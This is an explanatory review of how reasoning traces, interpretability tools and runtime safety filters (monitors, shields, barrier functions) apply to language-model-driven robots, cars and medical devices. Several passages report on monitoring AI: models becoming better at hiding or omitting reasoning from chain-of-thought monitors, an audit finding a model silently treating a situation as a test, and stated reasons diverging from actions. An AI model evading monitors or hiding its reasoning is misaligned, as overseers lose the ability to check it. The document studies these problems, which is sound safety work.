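Training with Pinocchio produced the most consistent reasoning, but almost four in ten traces still contained at least one inconsistency, and path error was about 4% higher than when training for accuracy alone. Rewarding only an accurate path also raised consistency, from 27.7% to 43.4%, so good driving and consistent reasoning do not always conflict.

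One weakness of the consistency figures is that Gemini produced both the labels used to train Pinocchio and the final scores, so the model may have learned to produce what Gemini in particular rates as consistent. Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Pinocchio was least accurate on the two pairs that involve the scene description, and the model trained to resemble an expert's reasoning did better on those pairs.

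A second test comes closer to testing whether the stated reasons affect the chosen path. The team took 66 German scenes and used an image generator to add a hazard to each, such as a fire, a vehicle on the wrong side of the road or a falling cyclist. The model trained with Pinocchio chose a suitable path in 31.8% of scenes and wrote suitable reasoning in 18.2%. In 7.6% of scenes, it did both and the path followed from the stated reason. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6%.

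Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but 7.6% of 66 scenes is five and 4.6% is about three, so the difference could easily be chance. The gap between the columns is more informative. The Pinocchio model's path responded to the hazard in about 21 scenes and its text in only about 12, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted suitably to something its reasoning didn't properly cover. None of the models had trained on generated images, which may have made them all perform worse than they would on a real road.

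Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe similar training for ordinary language models. They reward written reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer, without using a separate judge. The reasoning became more consistent with the answers in every setting they tried, and it also became more relevant to the final answer. Training without a judge avoids the circularity in the driving study, but these results don't show whether it would work for a model that outputs movements.

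### When the action departs from the plan

In one of the generated scenes, with a cyclist in the road, the model trained only for accuracy wrote that it needed to slow down but then sped up. Robot arms have the same problem. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model that writes the next step of its plan before it moves. On familiar tasks, 100% of the written plans were right, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the alphabet soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

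Wu and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, but they use the term differently from Foutter and colleagues. Wu and colleagues test whether the outcome matches the plan. A robot that tries to pick up the soup because of its plan, but fumbles, fails this test even though it gave its real reason for acting. A robot can also pass by doing what the plan describes for reasons that aren't in the plan.

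The proposed remedy, SEAL, works while the robot is running and needs no further training of the model. The model writes a step, then generates ten possible series of movements, and a simulator predicts how each would end. GPT-4o, now an old model, compares images of the start of the task and the predicted end with the written step, and answers yes or no. The robot carries out the first series that gets a yes.

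On familiar tasks, SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials. On new combinations of known skills, such as putting two objects never paired in training into a basket, it improved on earlier methods by up to 15%. Every method did much worse on the hardest change, a new background and camera angle. SEAL succeeded 45% of the time there, over 17% better than the next best method.

Ten candidates help only if some are good. Suppose 30% of the candidates would do what the plan describes, and the checker accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 27 good and 7 bad, so the robot carries out a good one 79% of the time. If only 5% are good, the checker accepts an average of 4.5 good and 9.5 bad, and the figure falls to 32%. Wu and colleagues also name the quality of the candidates and the checker's errors as the two limits on their method.

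The tests also gave SEAL an advantage that no real robot has, because the simulator that predicted outcomes was a copy of the one the robot worked in. In a real kitchen, a learned model of the world would have to predict outcomes such as whether a wet mug slips. The checker looks only at the beginning and end of a movement, so it would probably accept one that drags a sleeve through the butter on the way to the right shelf. With ten candidates, each decision took 347 milliseconds, which is acceptable between steps but too slow to catch a falling mug.

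### What the policy contributes

A planner's log can't show why a skill does what it does after it starts. In the Electronic Arts game, the hybrid team's players jumped a lot. The planner only chose among four skills, so the jumping came from the policies. People who played against the team explained it differently. One thought a player was jumping to protect itself, but wasn't sure it had meant to end up on top of a tree. Another thought the players were dodging bullets, a third saw them taking shortcuts over walls, and a fourth found the jumping erratic.

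These policies are about as simple as modern ones get. Each has 20 named inputs, such as the distance to an enemy, and two layers of 128 units, or roughly 20,000 weights. Even so, an engineer could read every weight and still not know why the players jump. In all four skills, each jump reduced the reward slightly, but each point of damage reduced it at least twice as much, so jumping to dodge attacks could have raised the total reward. The jumps may also be left over from training, which slightly encouraged varied actions. Running the same policies without enemies would help to decide between these explanations, because a player that jumps just as often in an empty arena isn't dodging.

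The hand-written behaviour tree was much easier to understand. Several participants noticed, without seeing its code, that its players went for a pickup whenever their health fell to a certain level.

One standard tool for larger policies is to cover one part of the camera image at a time and measure how much the action changes. If covering the mug's handle changes the grip and covering the kettle doesn't, the policy is using the handle. This shows which inputs matter, but not what the policy does with them. A covered image may also be so unlike the training images that the policy reacts to the covering itself.

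Another method is to train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the policy. A tree might contain the rule "if the fingertips sense slipping, close the hand further", which anyone can read. But the rule describes the tree, which only approximates the policy. If the tree matches the policy on 97% of steps and the policy acts 200 times a second, the two differ six times a second on average. These mismatches may be concentrated in the rare situations that lead to accidents, where an explanation is most useful.

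If the policy comes with a value function, engineers can read its estimates too, but these can be wrong. Wu and colleagues compared SEAL with a method that uses such a function to choose movements. The function's values rose steadily as the robot made progress on familiar tasks, but they overestimated its progress on new combinations of tasks. An engineer who relied on those estimates to explain the robot's behaviour would have concluded that the task was nearly done.

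Engineers can also give the logs to a language model and ask it to explain what the policy did. The explanation will usually be fluent, but it is only a hypothesis, because the language model has no access to the policy's computation unless someone provides it. Engineers can test the explanation by deriving a prediction from it. If the hand opened because the mug was too heavy, it should hold a lighter mug, and they can run both cases in simulation. Even a correct prediction may reveal more about physics than about the network, since almost any gripper would drop a mug that is heavy enough. A better test would also vary one property at a time and compare the explanation with rivals, such as that the mug was wet.

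### Checking actions against reasons that may be false

Written reasoning can still be useful when it isn't the real cause of the action. A plan is also a prediction of what the robot will do, and a program or a person can check the robot's behaviour against it. If the written step is "carry the mug to the sofa" and the robot turns towards the stove, something is wrong, whatever the real reason for the plan. SEAL works this way and doesn't need the text to be faithful in Foutter and colleagues' sense. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make a related case for monitoring language models' reasoning in general. They acknowledge that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, and recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

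This reply is convincing for errors where the action departs from the text, but it doesn't help when both contain the same mistake. If the planner mistakes a vase for a mug and writes "pick up the mug", and the robot then picks up the vase, the text and the action agree. A checker that makes the same mistake will approve the action. The text also has to be specific enough for an action to contradict it, and almost any movement is consistent with "handle the object appropriately".

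An engineer also can't tell what to repair just from seeing that a robot's actions match its text. Suppose a robot writes that it is rinsing a mug because the mug is dirty, but it actually rinses every mug because all the mugs in its training were dirty. Its actions will match its text for every dirty mug. The engineer will see the difference only when someone asks for a clean mug that contains medicine and the robot rinses the medicine out.

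Recent evidence on language models suggests that their written reasoning will become less informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

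Models have become better at solving hard problems without writing out their working, and at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when the misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

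None of these tests involved robots, but they matter for planners. Written reasoning is most likely to be the real reasoning when a model could not have solved the problem without it. Choosing between "pick up the mug" and "go to the counter" is easy for a current model, so it can probably decide before writing an explanation, though that explanation may still be correct.

Researchers are therefore also trying to read the planner's internal state directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together, one to describe a vector from inside the model in words and the other to try to rebuild the vector from that description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have carried much of its information. In an audit of Claude Opus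 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Because the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, and a description can be false, the team confirmed its findings with other methods.

Applied to a planner, such a tool might show whether the model represented the mug as full when it called "pick up". Fully explaining the model's computation is a much more distant goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its effort from fully explaining neural networks to methods that can help with safety soon, such as monitoring internal activity and finding the causes of particular failures. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

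Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons in language and image models are understandable as they are. If this is right, planners would be easier to study, and perhaps so would policies built on the same kind of network. An engineer investigating a broken mug would still need the logs, because even a complete explanation of the planner wouldn't show whether the state report it received was true.

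## Enforcing safety limits while the system runs

Engineers who can't tell why a robot reaches for a mug can still limit how fast its arm moves near a person. A small program compares each motor command with the sensor readings, many times a second, and changes or blocks any command that would break a limit. This works even if nobody understands the planner or the low-level policy, as long as the limit covers the hazard and the readings are right.

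### Rare harm and average success

Safe operation means harm of a given severity stays below a stated rate under stated conditions. For the mug robot, the target might be at most one minor burn in 100,000 deliveries and one serious burn in 100 million, in homes without small children. The conditions matter as much as the rates, because a robot that is safe around adults may not be safe around a toddler.

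Developers need to report both average task success and how often the system causes harm. Suppose one robot completes 90% of its deliveries and leaves the mug on the counter whenever it fails, while another completes 99% but scalds someone once in 1,000 deliveries. The second robot has the higher success rate even though it injures people. The harm rate is also insufficient by itself, because a robot that never moves harms nobody but delivers nothing.

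A standard way to account for harm in reinforcement learning is to give each harmful event a cost, then look for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions, points out that a policy can meet such a budget and still cause a rare catastrophe. For example, a policy that spills one mug in 100, at a cost of 1 per spill, has an expected cost of 0.01 per delivery. So does a policy that causes a severe burn, at a cost of 1,000, once in 100,000 deliveries. Any budget that allows the first policy therefore also allows the second, and a cost that counts only collisions would miss both the spill and the burn.

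### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot has made n deliveries without hurting anyone. If each delivery causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 1,000 clean deliveries, the true rate of harm could therefore still be 0.3%, which at 20 deliveries a day means an accident about every 17 days. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean deliveries, which would take one robot more than 400 years or a fleet of 1,000 robots five months. A single accident in 1,000 deliveries raises the bound to about 0.47%.

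The rule also assumes independent trials. A thousand deliveries in one kitchen reveal little about a home with a glass door that the camera misses. If the danger depends mainly on the home, each home counts as roughly one trial. Even if nobody got hurt in a test of 30 homes, the number Figure used for Helix 2.5, almost 10% of homes could still have a dangerous fault. Wang and colleagues note that a test without collisions supports a claim only about the tested version, environment and amount of use, so the count may have to start again after an update to the planner.

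Engineers can find faults faster by searching for failures than by waiting for them. However, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that an unsuccessful search proves nothing about the cases it did not reach. Formal verification can cover every case in a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, but it becomes harder as the rules grow more complex, and the model may leave out a hazard such as a glass door. Since neither testing nor proof can easily cover a whole stack, many engineers try to enforce a few limits with a component small enough to check thoroughly.

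### A monitor and a backup controller

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor overrides a learned controller when the machine nears a safety limit. The classic version, the Simplex design, has two controllers. An advanced controller, such as a trained policy, normally runs the machine. When a safety condition is about to fail, the monitor switches to a simpler backup controller that can bring the machine to a safe state. Engineers then have to trust the monitor and the backup, but not the trained policy.

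The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. It moves towards them at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It covers 0.2 m before the brakes act and another 0.25 m while slowing down, so the monitor must switch when the robot is at least 0.95 m away. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, they cover 0.7 m in the 0.7 seconds it takes to stop, so the monitor must switch at 1.65 m or earlier. A robot that only stops still can't prevent the person from walking into it.

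Stopping may also be dangerous. A humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power, and a sudden stop can spill boiling water from a pot it is carrying. The backup for a walking robot has to keep it balanced, and today's balance controllers are often trained networks. In that case, the Simplex argument is much weaker, because the backup, which is supposed to be simple, is as hard to verify as the policy it replaces.

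A cautious monitor can make a robot look safe by constantly stopping it. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting task success along with false alarms, the delay before an intervention takes effect, and how often the system recovers. A correct alarm does not protect anyone if it comes too late for the robot to brake.

### Shields

A shield removes dangerous actions from the policy's choices at every step, rather than waiting for trouble and then handing over control. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes the usual way to build one. Engineers list a finite set of situations, the actions available in each, and every result the surroundings could produce. An algorithm treats this as a game in which the surroundings always produce the worst result for the robot. It works backwards from the forbidden situations to find every situation from which harm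 is unavoidable. The shield blocks only actions that could lead to one of these situations, so it interferes as little as possible.

Position alone isn't enough to identify these situations. As Cano and colleagues put it, a car one metre from a wall is safe when parked and lethal at high speed. Suppose the mug robot moves along a corridor divided into cells, covered three cells in the last step, and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. It will cover at least two more cells in the next step and one in the step after that before it can stop. If only two free cells remain, a collision is certain, even though the robot's present cell is safe. The shield therefore has to block the earlier acceleration that led to this state.

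Enforcing limits on a robot's motion requires remembering where it was. Cano and colleagues prove that a limit on speed requires the last position, a limit on acceleration the last two, and a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, the last three. The number of possible histories grows quickly with the size of the space. A corridor of 100 cells has a million possible histories of three positions, and a floor of 100 by 100 cells has a trillion. Their algorithm reduces computation by solving for the speed limit first, then checking accelerations only for the histories that meet that limit.

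The shield's guarantee covers only the outcomes that engineers included in the game. If they assume that people move at no more than 1.5 m/s, the shield may allow an unsafe action when a child runs at 3 m/s. But assuming 3 m/s everywhere may leave the robot with no permitted way through a doorway.

### Control barrier functions

Robots move continuously, and a control barrier function avoids dividing their movement into cells. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive on the safe side of a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The controller must always satisfy

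ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the limit quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer. If h starts at h₀ and the condition always holds, then after t seconds h is at least h₀e^(−αt), which shrinks but never reaches zero.

Suppose again that the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person. If the distance between them is d, then h = d − 0.5. At a distance of 1.5 m, h is 1.0, and with α = 1 per second the condition becomes ḣ ≥ −1, so the robot may approach at no more than 1 m/s. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at 1.0 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m, and at 0.5 m the robot may not get any closer.

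The condition limits how fast the gap closes, whoever is moving. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.8 m/s when they are 1.0 m apart, the gap may shrink at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s or faster. This requires room behind the robot and a measurement of the person's speed.

A safety filter makes the smallest change to a trained policy's command that satisfies the condition. For example, at 1.5 m from a stationary person, the policy might command 1.4 m/s towards the person and 0.5 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the person to 1.0 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. With a single limit, the correction is a short formula that a computer can evaluate at every control step.

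The choice of α depends on how hard the robot can brake. With α = 5 per second, the robot could approach at 5 m/s from the same 1.5 m. To keep satisfying the condition, it would have to slow down at α²h, which is 25 m/s² here, compared with 1 m/s² when α is 1. No ordinary household robot can brake that hard, so the formula would permit a speed too high for the robot to stop in time. This simple barrier assumes the robot can change its velocity instantly. A more realistic one has to include speed and braking, for the same reason that a shield has to store earlier positions.

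The filter must also act often. A robot that moved at 1 m/s for two seconds without a new check would use up its one-metre margin and go another metre past the limit. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove that the continuous condition carries over to a simulation with discrete steps, apart from an error that disappears as the steps get shorter. They give 0.01 seconds as a typical maximum step length. A language model that takes several seconds to answer is too slow for this, so the filter has to run below it, next to the motors.

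An override also affects the layers above it. If the filter keeps slowing the robot because someone is standing by the counter, the subgoal "go to the counter" never finishes. The planner needs to receive the reason, or it may send the same subgoal again. Developers who train on the robot's logs have to record both the command the policy proposed and the one the motors carried out. Wang and colleagues warn that otherwise a model of the robot's physics would learn from actions the robot never took.

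### CBF-RL: training with the limit

A filter that keeps correcting a policy can make the robot's movements slow and awkward, because the policy has never learned about the limit. In October 2025, Yang and colleagues at Caltech built the barrier into reinforcement learning. During training in simulation, a filter corrects each unsafe command before the robot carries it out. The policy also receives a penalty, which grows with how far its command broke the condition and how much the filter changed it. With the settings from their navigation test, the command of 1.4 m/s at 1.5 m gives 0.4 for the first part of the penalty and about 0.47 for the second, before weighting.

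In that test, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. Each version ran in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Filter on during the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | Yes | 99.0% |
| Filter only | Yes | 98.8% |
| Filter and penalty | No | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | No | 91.9% |
| Neither | No | 51.4% |
| Filter only | No | 38.7% |

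The policy trained with the filter alone relied on it so heavily that, with the filter off, it did worse than a policy trained without one. Adding the penalty solved most of this problem. The penalty alone did almost as well as the combination, and the difference of eight runs in 1,000 could easily be chance. The combination had a clearer advantage, 91.7% against 87.6%, when the team added random disturbances to the robot's movement.

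Yang and colleagues' results support keeping the filter more than they support the claim that the method can operate safely without one. Switching the filter off raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000 runs, which would be unacceptable if the obstacles were people. Even the 10 failures with the filter on are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.7%.

The team then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine with no filter. When an operator commanded the G1 to walk into an obstacle, the robot changed its velocity and avoided the obstacle. For stairs, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot climbed steps 0.3 m high without a camera view of them, relying on its sense of its own joints and movement. With a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on the risers and stumbled. The policy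 trained with the barrier also got the robot up lower concrete stairs outdoors.

These runs show that the training carries over to a real robot, but they don't give a failure rate. The mathematical result covers only a simplified robot that follows a safe velocity exactly. The G1's network outputs target positions for 12 leg joints, and no proof shows that its steps will keep h positive. Yang and colleagues leave out the runtime filter partly because noisy sensors make it unreliable. The trained policy also receives noisy measurements, although it may have learned to tolerate them.

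### Three layers with separate promises

A barrier near the motors can't determine whether the robot should be in the room. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes three safety layers. Each layer has a guarantee that holds with some probability as long as its assumption is true, and that guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. This is a position paper with no experiments.

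| Layer | Information it uses | What it assumes | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the person's role and the written policies | An authorised person made the request | The plan goes only to permitted places, has the right conditional steps and breaks no policy |
| Operational | Sensor data about the present situation | The plan meets the user layer's promise | The robot acts only in conditions for which it has approval, and gets less freedom as conditions worsen |
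| Functional | The robot's movement, moment by moment | The robot is in approved conditions and within its speed limit | No collision, no excessive force, and a correction or safe stop after any violation |

In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it and not disturb anyone's rest. The user layer rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours. The operational layer blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into its path, and limits the force of its arm as it hands over a glass. In Room 18, someone has moved the furniture, so the functional layer sends a new obstacle map upwards and the system revises the plan.

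Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer can make all these checks, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Authorisation has to come before any action, since physical actions are often irreversible. Checking whether Room 15 is available requires sensor data that doesn't exist when the request arrives, and whether the arm presses too hard can only be checked once it is moving. They conclude that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages either omits one of these checks or hides the three stages inside one component.

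The argument for continuous control during movement is convincing, but the case for separating the user and operational layers is weaker. A robot can usually look around safely before it moves, so a single check could assess the request and the camera images together before any irreversible action. Bensalem and colleagues would probably reply that such a check contains two hidden stages. But if every counterexample counts as a hidden version of the three-layer design, the claim that three layers are necessary is true largely by definition. Their better argument is the practical one that engineers can test and audit stages separately only if the boundaries between them are explicit.

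Another doubtful premise is that one layer's guarantee makes the next layer's assumption true. The operational layer relies on an estimate of the situation, which may be wrong. The corridor may also change a second after approval. The design requires the operational layer to keep monitoring for such changes, but until it detects one, the functional layer's guarantee has no basis.

To combine the layers, Bensalem and colleagues multiply the probability of each promise, given that the earlier ones hold. Their illustrative figures give

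0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857

This would mean a broken promise in about one request in seven, far too often for a care home. The example's numbers are also inconsistent. A second formula, also described as exact, gives 0.826 for the same probability. A third, presented as a lower bound, gives a higher value, 0.830. It is actually an upper bound because it leaves out the case in which all three layers fail at once.

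Real probabilities would be difficult to obtain, as the paper acknowledges. Each step of a language model's output depends on the steps before it, so standard statistics for independent trials don't apply, and a new model requires new estimates. The product does show that all three promises have to hold. If the user layer approves a harmful plan, the functional layer will avoid collisions but still carry out the plan.

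### Hazards of meaning

Suppose someone asks the robot for a drink, and it pours cleaning fluid from an unmarked bottle into a cup. The arm moves slowly, keeps its distance from people and grips the bottle with the right force, so every barrier function stays positive throughout. The danger comes from what the liquid is and what a cup is for. Barrier functions based on distance and force include neither, so improving them would not prevent the harm.

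The contaminated cutting board in SIMMER is a hazard of the same kind. Checking the plan before it starts can catch some of these hazards. For example, a rule could allow only drinks to go into a cup, but it works only if the state report identifies the liquid correctly.

This case also suggests that a user layer cannot settle what an instruction means before the robot observes its surroundings. "Pour the bottle into the cup" may be harmless or deadly depending on what the bottle contains. The operational layer has the sensor data, but it would stop the robot only if its approved conditions covered the contents of bottles.

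When a hazard depends on what something is, engineers can sometimes substitute a fact that a simple sensor can check. For example, they might block a robot from pouring unless a reader detects an electronic tag that marks the container as holding a drink. This rule would also stop the robot from pouring harmless water from an untagged jug, and the robot could still pour cleaning fluid if somebody had refilled a tagged bottle with it. The approach suits a hospital ward, where staff control the supplies, better than a private kitchen.

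### Safeguards that fail with the planner

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables both a component and the safeguard meant to catch its errors. Wang and colleagues warned in October 2026 that a filter can fail in this way if it shares the planner's camera feed, map or internal estimate of the situation. Suppose a person stands 0.8 m from the robot, but glare makes the camera system estimate 1.5 m. The planner sends the robot forward. The filter applies its formula correctly to the same wrong estimate, computes h = 1.0 and permits 1 m/s, when the correct maximum is 0.3 m/s.

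A few shared faults can make a second check much less effective. Suppose the planner and the filter each miss a person once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both miss once in a million encounters. If 10% of each one's misses come from a shared cause such as glare, both miss about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Testing each part separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still miss once in 1,000 encounters.

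If engineers know the largest possible error in the distance estimate, they can subtract it from the estimate. With an error of up to 0.2 m, the robot at an estimated 1.5 m from the person would treat h as 0.8 and approach at no more than 0.8 m/s. This doesn't help when the camera system misses the person completely, because there is no distance to correct.

Wang and colleagues recommend safeguards that rely on at least partly independent observations and models. For the mug robot, a laser scanner could measure distances without using the camera, and force sensors in the joints could stop the arm on contact, whatever the map shows. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a functional layer based on a physical model that shares nothing with the language model. Using different language models in the upper layers helps less, because they were trained on much of the same data and all process the same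 plan. Separate sensors can also share a weakness. A glass door may be invisible to both the camera and the laser scanner, and both stop working if they share a power supply and it fails.

Someone can also tamper with the state report deliberately, and any safeguard that relies on the same report will then work from false information.

Testing each part separately doesn't reveal these shared faults, so engineers have to create some on purpose. Wang and colleagues propose trials with faulty sensors, delayed alarms, a disabled monitor and an unavailable backup controller. A simple trial for the mug robot would be to cover the planner's camera, put a dummy in the robot's path and see whether the robot still stops.

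## Trials in driving, medicine, energy and robotics, and the rules they must meet

What counts as a safe stop depends on the field. A service robot can lock its arm, but switching off an insulin pump doesn't remove the insulin it has already delivered. Designers also give the language model different amounts of control, as four published systems show. In the driving and insulin systems, the model gives hints or advice instead of subgoals, so it isn't strictly a planner.

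| Field | What the language model does | What the low-level controller does | Who has the last word | Where the team tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Summarises the traffic and sets priorities for training | Steers, accelerates and brakes | The trained policy | One simulated town |
| Insulin | Suggests a dose | Proposes a dose every three minutes | Fixed medical limits | Ten simulated adults |
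| Home heating | Picks one of four controllers or mixes two | Proposes heating or cooling power | The language model, within the controllers' proposals | One simulated house |
| Power-plant maintenance | Splits an order into steps and assigns robots | Moves arms and wheels | Distance and force limits | A mock-up |

### Driving: hints instead of commands

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *HCRMP* that a leading language model avoided hallucination in only about 57.95% of its answers on essential driving tasks. They conclude that such a model should not command a car.

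The figure comes from the team's own test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a March 2025 model that is weak by current standards. The test used text descriptions of traffic situations to ask about hazards, road types, road signs, speed, and steering. Scores on these five subjects ranged from 29.88% to 82.22%, with an unweighted average of 57.95%. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't calculate the margin of error. It also counts any false, irrelevant or inconsistent answer as a hallucination, which makes the figure closer to an ordinary error rate than to the stricter measure in HEAL.

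In the team's design, the language model condenses the type of road, the density of traffic and the directions of the most important road users into 13 numbers. The driving policy receives these along with camera images and the planned route. A search program also adds passages from traffic rules to the model's prompt, and the model then sets weights for safety, comfort and efficiency. The weights affect only training. Three networks estimate how much better or worse each action was than expected on each goal, and the training algorithm uses the weighted sum of these estimates.

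Suppose an overtaking manoeuvre scores −2 for safety, 0 for comfort and +4 for efficiency. With weights of 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15, the weighted sum is −0.7, and the policy learns to overtake less in such situations. With weights of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, it is +1.4, and the policy learns to overtake more. A language model can therefore lead a driving policy to take more risks without controlling the car directly.

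The system succeeded in 80.3% of runs in the CARLA simulator, averaged over four scenarios at three traffic densities. In ordinary overtaking and merging it averaged 92.3%, compared with 73.8% for a policy trained without a language model. In the two more dangerous scenarios, where a pedestrian steps out from a blind spot or vehicles surround the car, it crashed in about 32% of runs, compared with 43.7% for VLM-RL, a rival in which a vision-language model supplies the reward. (The paper's "11.4%" reduction is the difference in percentage points.) The language model seems to help in these scenarios. With medium traffic in the surrounded-car scenario, success fell from 69% to 40% when the team removed the model's description of the traffic, and to 48% when it replaced the model's weights with fixed, equal ones.

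Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of wrong hints. In dense traffic, the car overtook successfully 85% of the time with correct hints and 67% of the time when the language model had missed something, such as a construction site. Keeping the language model away from the controls therefore limited the effect of its errors but didn't eliminate it. The policy without a language model succeeded 62% of the time in a similar scenario, so wrong hints may be no worse than having no hints.

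The choice of language model made little difference in the hardest version of the surrounded-car scenario, where success stayed between 59% and 64% across five models. The team sees this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that producing the hints doesn't require a good model. A more detailed prompt lowered success in medium traffic from 69% to 62%, apparently in part because the model answered too late more often.

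The design is far from ready for public roads. The team has not tried it in a real car, the paper describes no runtime filter that could override the policy, and nearly a third of the dangerous runs ended in a collision.

### Insulin: an adviser with more power than its name suggests

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose between about 70 and 180 mg/dL, but too much can push it dangerously low. In *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Lops, Ramdan and colleagues (2026) use a small language model, Falcon-RW-1B, to advise a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy's inputs are the current glucose level, its trend, the insulin still active in the body and the time of day.

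The adviser's clinical knowledge is very thin. The team trained it on artificial examples in which the right dose was

dose = 0.05 × (glucose − 100) + random noise

with negative values set to zero. At 145 mg/dL, this gives about 2.3 units. The examples also mention the time and the carbohydrates in a meal, but neither affects the dose. The adviser therefore learned a noisy straight line, which a program could compute without a language model. The team didn't test such a program, though it does acknowledge that the adviser needs validation with clinical data.

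A supervisor combines the doses that the policy and the adviser suggest. It measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different doses, and treats a narrow spread as a sign of confidence. The supervisor uses the policy's dose alone only if the spread is narrow and the two suggestions differ by less than 0.01 units a minute. If the spread is wide, it gives the adviser's dose 60% of the weight. Otherwise, it averages the two.

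At 200 mg/dL, for example, the adviser's formula gives 5 units over 15 minutes, or 0.33 units a minute. If a confident policy proposes 0.10, the combined rate is 0.22, more than twice the policy's proposal. Lops and colleagues write that the policy mainly determines the dose when it is confident, but under their rule the adviser gets at least half the weight whenever the two clearly disagree.

Neither model can override the fixed limits. The pump stops when glucose is below 90 mg/dL, gives at most 0.02 units a minute between 90 and 110, and changes its rate by no more than 0.03 units a minute at each step. After a low reading, a further cap applies for half an hour.

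The team tested each controller on ten simulated adults over 20 days with varying meals. PID, the third controller in the table, is a standard formula that responds to how large an error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

| Average result | Policy with adviser | Policy alone | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.0% | 71.8% | 59.2% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.4% | 5.3% | 22.7% |
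| Insulin per day (units) | 56.9 | 49.6 | 20.7 |

The adviser's effect varied widely between patients. One simulated adult's time below 70 mg/dL fell from 20.7% to zero, while another's rose from 0.3% to 11.3%, or about 2.7 hours a day. Excluding the first of these patients, the average fell only from 3.6% to 2.6%. The fixed limits didn't prevent the low readings because insulin keeps acting after the pump stops, so the pump has to react before glucose gets too low.

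The comparison also gave the combined system an advantage. PID ran with the simulator's default settings, and the policy had trained for only 16 simulated days. The team didn't test model predictive control, the method used in current commercial pumps. The PID figures are also strange, because patients who received less than half as much insulin with the same meals should not have had far more low readings. The higher insulin dose may explain part of the combined system's better result, as Lops and colleagues acknowledge. No real patient has used the system.

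### Energy: choosing controllers and assigning robots

Heating is one of the easier jobs for a language model because a house warms up slowly. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology put a language model above four controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Every five minutes, each controller proposes a heating or cooling power. The language model receives the proposals, the temperature, the forecast electricity price and the reward each proposal would earn in the next step. It selects one proposal or a weighted mix of two.

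Mixing two proposals limits the harm the model can do, because the result always lies between them. If the model gives an unusable answer twice, PPO, the best of the four controllers, takes over. But this fallback doesn't detect valid answers that are poor choices.

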